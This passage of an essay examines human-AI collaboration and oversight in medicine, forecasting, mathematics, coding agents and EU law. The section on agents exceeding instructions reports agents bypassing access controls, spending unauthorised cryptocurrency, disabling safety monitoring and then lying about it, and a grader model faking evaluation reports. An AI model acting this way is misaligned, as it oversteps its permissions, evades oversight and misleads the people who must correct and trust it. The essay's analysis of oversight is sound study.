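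The two procedures together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 of these were found only with AI and 24 only with ordinary reading. The AI procedure therefore found 228 cancers and ordinary reading found 198. But 11 of the 24 cancers that radiologists found only with ordinary reading were in mammograms that, in the AI procedure, the program had cleared and no radiologist had read.

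Radiologists could therefore still improve on the program's decisions, but if it cleared 63.6% of the women, or about 19,900, they would have to read about 1,800 of those women's mammograms to find each extra cancer. They would also call back some healthy women. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many radiologists a country has and what else they could be reading.

### When a human forecast improves an average

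In medicine, the doctor usually decides whether to accept the AI's advice. In forecasting, a person and a model can each give a probability for the same event, such as an election result, and a formula averages the two, so nobody has to choose between them.

In 2024, the best human forecasts were still more accurate than those of language models. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched the news and estimated probabilities. It was less accurate than the combined forecasts of people on prediction websites, but the average of the two was more accurate than the people's forecasts alone. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that forecasters with excellent records still beat the best model of the time. Models have improved so much since then that neither result settles whether adding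 human forecasts still makes the best models' forecasts more accurate.

The mathematics of averaging shows what it would take. Suppose that the model's forecasts are typically wrong by m and the person's by h, and that neither is consistently too high or too low. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If the person's forecast gets weight w, the average squared error of the combination is

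(1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

Giving the person's estimate some weight helps only if r < m/h, where m and h are the typical errors of the model and the person, and r is the correlation between their errors. For example, if the model is typically off by 10 percentage points and the person by 15, the person can help as long as the correlation is below 0.67.

| Weight on the person, with r = 0.5 | Average squared error |
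|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | 100 |
| 1/7 | 96 |
| 1/2 | 119 |
| 1 (person alone) | 225 |

A plain average makes the forecast worse, but a small weight on the person makes it slightly better. If a new model is off by only 5 points, the same person can no longer help, because the correlation between the person's errors and the model's would have to be below 0.33. People who read the model's forecast before making their own are also likely to share more of its errors. A forecaster who wants to keep improving a strong model's forecasts therefore needs information or methods that the model lacks, and should probably write down their own forecast before looking at the model's.

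### What people contributed to mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have contributed to the AI results of 2026 in several ways, including by choosing the problems. In the summer, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. Willison reported on his blog that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. If there were many, choosing problems that suited the model may have mattered a good deal.

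People also steer the models. Shortly before, Anthropic had spent $100,000 using Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography. One instruction read "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Asking for harder results takes some sense of what would count as important. Willison wanted to see the instructions for OpenAI's ten problems, because without them outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had.

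Computers did much of the checking. OpenAI published versions of its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. People did only part of the explaining, since a model used records of its own reasoning to write an account of how each proof was developed.

People and AI worked together in a different way in a search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A straight line through two such solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can produce infinitely many others. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the rest, apart from a finite number of special ones. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

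Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A computer can quickly confirm that 32 solutions fit the equation and are independent. Proving that there isn't a 33rd independent solution is much harder, so the records are given as "at least".

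Elkies supplied the central idea twenty years before AI helped to exploit it, but that doesn't mean he or anyone else had to take part in the search.

Terence Tao expects people to keep taking part in mathematics. In June he described a future of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split a complex problem into pieces, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. The elliptic curve searches fit this description quite well, and Tao's division of labour resembles the one associated with more synergy in the *AutoAnalysis* review. But OpenAI's ten proofs, two months later, are hard to describe as merely technical work. If models can also find the main idea, the creative part left for people may be deciding which problems to work on.

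### How proof checking makes mathematics more like chess

A proof written in Lean has a result almost as clear as that of a chess game, because the computer either accepts or rejects it. Models can train on that result much as chess programs train on the results of games. A person who reads an accepted proof can make it shorter or clearer, but not more correct.

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, and that statement may not be what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for whole numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every whole number n is therefore false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when n is 0. In a long definition, such a slip could turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, and a model could then prove it without solving the real problem. Somebody has to check that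 the statement matches the intended meaning, but that is far less work than checking a proof of thousands of lines, and another model could help.

Winning is also always the goal in chess, whereas a mathematician with an accepted proof may still want to know why the theorem is true or what else the method could prove. Jake Boggan worked on and off for 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about routes through networks. When he learned in October that OpenAI had a proof, he wrote that the news made him sad, though he had enjoyed the work. The proof settles the conjecture, but it can't replace the enjoyment he got from working on it.

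### Fields compared

Willison told the New York Times that programmers "have it easy" compared with lawyers, because no program can check a legal brief for invented facts the way tests check code. When results are easy to check, developers can train better models, and people can tell whether they are still useful. Chess players could find out by playing a few hundred games. A hospital would need years of patients' results, so it could keep a doctor whose corrections do harm, or remove one who was preventing rare deaths, without noticing for a long time.

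The table gives a judgement for each field as of late 2026. Several entries in the last column are based on little evidence, especially those for software and forecasting.

| Field | Can people check results cheaply? | Does a person improve the machine's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, at an hour or two per game | Yes | No |
| Writing code that has good tests | Yes | Sometimes, mainly by finding what the tests miss |
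| Deciding what software should do | No | Yes, where the goal is unclear |
| Diagnosis from written cases | Yes, when the answer is already known | Usually not |
| Breast screening | No, it takes years of follow-up | Probably, but at a high cost per cancer found |
| Basic medical care | No | Yes, at least by examining and treating patients |
| Forecasting | Yes, but only after the event | Only if the person's errors differ enough from the model's |
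| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, with a proof checker | Sometimes, by supplying a method |
| Choosing and explaining mathematics | No | Probably |

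## Whether people must stay for responsibility and control

A hospital might find that its diagnostic program does slightly better without a doctor and still want a doctor to make the decision. No chess result could show that this was a mistake, because a player who makes a bad move only loses a game they agreed to play. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can demand to know how it happened and who will pay. A tenant who loses a home because of a badly drafted legal document can demand the same, as can a worker whom faulty payroll software has underpaid for a year.

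### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

One reason to keep a person in the loop is legal liability. An AI system has no money and can't go to prison, so the law has to hold some person or organisation liable for what it does. But whoever is liable needn't approve each decision. A railway company can be liable when its automatic signals fail, although nobody there approved each signal change.

Consent is another reason to keep people involved, since a patient has to agree to an operation and may refuse to let a machine decide whether to offer one. But a patient who knew that a program was more accurate than the available doctors might prefer to rely on it alone, and a rule that a doctor must approve everything would deny them that choice.

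People may also want protection against a system that pursues the wrong goal. The calculation of whether to override a chess engine is valid only if the engine is trying to win. An agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might remove everyone who misses a phone call, and a more capable agent would only do it faster. A person who can stop the agent is useful even if they could never manage the list as well as it does.

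Lastly, people may want to govern themselves even if a machine would govern better. Voters sometimes choose bad governments, and few people consider that a reason to abolish elections. This is the only one of these reasons that would still apply if the machine were perfectly accurate and had perfectly good aims. But it applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to, since a town can still govern itself while a program plans the routes of its rubbish trucks.

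### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

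Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, how independently the system works and where it is used. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

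The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review; Data Protection Report, 2026). AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Ordinary programming isn't on the high-risk list, so the article will seldom require a company to keep a programmer.

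Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, warns in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is watching. The law can require developers to provide a stop button and an explanation of the output, but getting a tired supervisor to use them well is much harder.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

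The worry about wrong goals is more than hypothetical. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its models ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent got past a website's access controls to download data, and another spent cryptocurrency that its testers hadn't given it. In their written reasoning, both agents considered whether this was acceptable and then went ahead. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

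A few days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports.

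An agent has to be fairly capable to find a way around an obstacle, so better models won't necessarily cause fewer of these problems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have encouraged the behaviour in some cases. If a scoring program doesn't detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again.

Nineteen cases can't show how common such behaviour is without a count of the tasks that went normally. They are good evidence that capable agents still need limits, but weaker evidence that a person must approve each step. OpenAI responded mainly with technical measures. It cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its automated grading and extended its monitoring. The incidents are also evidence against leaving supervision entirely to other models, because in one of them a model working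 as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

### The dispute of November 2026

A month later, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

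Mills attributed similar views to Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. On the other side, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

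Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his view, no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

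The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested, since both reject government by AI and both sell agents that work with little supervision. The argument from self-driving cars applies the chess argument to safety. It works when nearly everyone agrees on the goal, in this case fewer deaths, because then only performance is in question. It doesn't apply to decisions about whose interests should come first.

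Amodei's distinction is sensible, but some tasks are hard to classify. A program that ranks patients for a scarce operation is completing a task but also deciding who waits. A country could hand over much of its government through such tasks without ever voting to do so. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People who didn't understand their financial or political systems could keep every formal power over them but be unable to use it.

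### Whether supervisors notice mistakes

Keeping a person in charge protects nobody if that person doesn't notice when the machine is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI help, the experts changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, so the changes left them with nine fewer right answers.

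The study reports a rate of automation bias of 38 out of 560, or about 7%. This understates how often experts abandon a correct judgment when the AI is wrong, because the 560 cases include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in 150 cases, for example, the experts switched to the AI's wrong answer in about a quarter of them. These switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

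Supervisors can also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI or another source, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. The kidney specialists working with GPT-5 were also reluctant to accept correct advice.

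The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they thought well of AI.

Some of this automation bias may come from participants who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. That is a good reason not to apply results from online workers to surgeons, but even experienced people become careless when the same question keeps coming up.

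### Approval without reading

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are harmless, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

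Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

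A person could still catch some of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If people noticed 13.6% of them, they would stop another 16, or about six at the rate they managed late in a session. They would also have to read all the harmless requests. At 30 seconds each, 400 requests a day would take more than three hours, and the agent would be waiting for much of that time.

These figures come from a company that was explaining why its product would now ask for permission less often, and the company benefits when its agents run for longer. The testers may also have cared less about the files than they would have about their own. But these problems can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 14% and 89%.

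More encouragingly, users in the same company's data reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through individual requests by reflex. Users may also reject more plans because plans are more often wrong, or more a matter of taste. Either way, people can contribute more by judging a plan, because that is where the agent's idea of the goal can differ from theirs.

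### The reverse centaur

An employer may have another use for a supervisor who has little chance of catching errors. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow uses "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine and "reverse centaur" for a machine assisted by a person. His example is a 2025 summer reading guide, published by the media company Hearst, that recommended many books a chatbot had made up.

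One freelance writer had produced almost all of the 64-page supplement that contained the guide. The journalist Jason Koebler remembered compiling similar lists as an intern with two other interns, an experienced editor and a department of fact-checkers. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, but he thinks nobody could have done so much work without it. He concludes that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, and calls him an "accountability sink", a phrase from the writer Dan Davies.

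The freelancer was a centaur by the definition used in chess, because he had the final say over every title, but he had no time to use it. Blodgett expects programmers to be in the same position if they have to answer for whatever "the chat bot living in a data center produces".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions that help distinguish a real supervisor from someone who is there to take the blame. Supervisors need to know that they are allowed to overrule the machine, and their training should include cases in which it is wrong. When they decide, they need information about the machine's confidence and limits. They also must be able to overrule it without harming their careers, which is difficult if their employer judges them by how many cases they finish.

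Better AI could make the unfairness worse. A radiologist who checks a program that misses one tumour in 100 scans has regular reminders to be careful. If the program misses one in 10,000, the radiologist may see no errors for a year and then be responsible for missing a cancer that almost anyone in the same position would have overlooked.

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler treats the reverse centaur as a step toward removing the person entirely. Delivery drivers, for example, would do less and less of the driving until a robot did the whole job. That seems likely if the employer keeps the person only for work the machine can't do yet. But if the law requires a person's signature, the job could continue long after the person has stopped catching the machine's mistakes.

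Lawmakers could prevent this by making the company liable instead of the employee, since the company chose the program and decided how many scans an hour each radiologist must approve. The company would then gain nothing by employing someone just to take the blame, and would pay for a supervisor only if that person caught enough mistakes to be worth the salary. That might mean fewer supervisors with more time for each case.

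### Whether supervisors keep their skills

Supervisors also need to stay good at the work they no longer do. InfoQ (2026) describes the "Leftover Principle", in which automation takes the routine problems and leaves people with the unusual ones. If an engineer used to deal with 100 system failures a year and an agent now fixes the easiest 95, the engineer can practise only on the five hardest.

Great Circle (2026) adds that engineers lose knowledge of the system as well as general skill. Someone who repaired a service last week may notice that one of its figures looks odd today. If an agent did the repair, nobody has that recent memory. Engineers who rarely investigate odd figures also gradually lose their sense of which ones matter.

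The problem may take a generation to appear. An InfoQ talk quotes an older observation about automation, that the people who supervise a new system often rely on skills they learned by doing the work by hand, which their successors won't have. This makes the fall in entry-level hiring more worrying, because today's beginners would be the supervisors of the 2040s.

These are engineers' arguments from experience, and they don't measure how much skill people lose or how quickly. They are plausible, but losing a skill doesn't always matter. According to the same talk, few programmers still write assembly language, the low-level instructions that compilers now produce for them. Compilers are reliable enough that hardly anyone needs to check their output. Coding agents that invent evidence or disable their own monitoring are nowhere near that reliable, so for now somebody has to keep the skill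 to check them.

Chess players have had strong engines for decades without losing the ability to play, and the best have probably improved. They study with an engine but compete without one, so they keep practising the whole skill and find out within hours where they went wrong. An engineer who accepts an agent's repair doesn't get that practice or feedback. Even in chess, the benefit depends on how people use the engine, as Vachier-Lagrave's warning about reading an engine's lines implies.

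Other professions could copy this by separating practice from live work. Engineers could diagnose simulated failures alone and then compare their answers with an agent's. Radiologists could do the same with old scans whose outcomes are known. Working alone first would be harder to justify with real patients, because the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own. The obvious obstacle is cost, because employers would have to pay for practice hours that produce nothing to sell, whereas chess professionals train as part of earning a living.

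### Approving actions, setting limits and stopping the machine

Evidence from Claude Code suggests that approving every action is a poor way to supervise a machine when there are many requests. A company can instead set limits in advance, check a sample of the results, or let the machine work while somebody keeps the power to stop it.

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
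| Approving each action | Harm from a single action, before it happens | Requests are frequent and nearly always harmless |
| Setting limits in advance | Anything outside the limits, with nobody watching | The harm lies within the limits, or the agent finds a way around them |
| Checking a sample | Repeated faults | The fault is rare, or one instance is a disaster |
| Keeping the power to stop | Further harm after somebody has noticed | Harm is fast, or nobody notices |

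Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be moving away from approving each action. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people who have had around 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%, but they also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. This looks more like a change in how they supervise than a loss of interest, though it could also mean that they give the agent harder tasks.

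Some people supervise AI more closely on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, who lets Claude write all his code without asking for approval and checks on three or four sessions when he needs to. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. He decides what to check mainly by whether it will affect other people, rather than by how good Claude is at the task.

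Limits on what an agent can do work without anyone watching. A sandbox, for example, confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer so that it can't damage anything outside. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that somebody has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new ability the agent needs, so people are tempted to loosen it. And as the OpenAI cases show, a persistent agent may try to get around a limit.

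How well sampling works depends on how common the fault is. If a share f of outputs contains a fault and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Outputs with a fault | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |

Auditing a sample assumes that the auditor will recognise a fault, which the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt. An auditor who checks 300 letters can easily discover that a benefits office's program often miscalculates rent, but would almost certainly miss the one letter in 10,000 that cuts off a disabled person's income by mistake. For decisions like that, the office could set a limit, such as requiring a person's agreement before the program stops any payment. A clerk is much more likely to read three such requests a day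 than 400.

The power to stop a machine is useful only if someone notices a problem. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't know about some of the incidents for months. People therefore need monitoring that the agent can't alter. Stopping also has to be safe, which is why Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state". A self-driving car that switches off on a motorway is more dangerous than one that continues to the next exit.

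Setting limits also lets people govern themselves without making every decision. A legislature can't rank each patient who needs an operation, but it can decide whether age should count, require hospitals to publish the rule, and give patients a way to appeal. If a program then ranks patients more accurately than doctors would, people can leave the ranking to it and still control what it is for.
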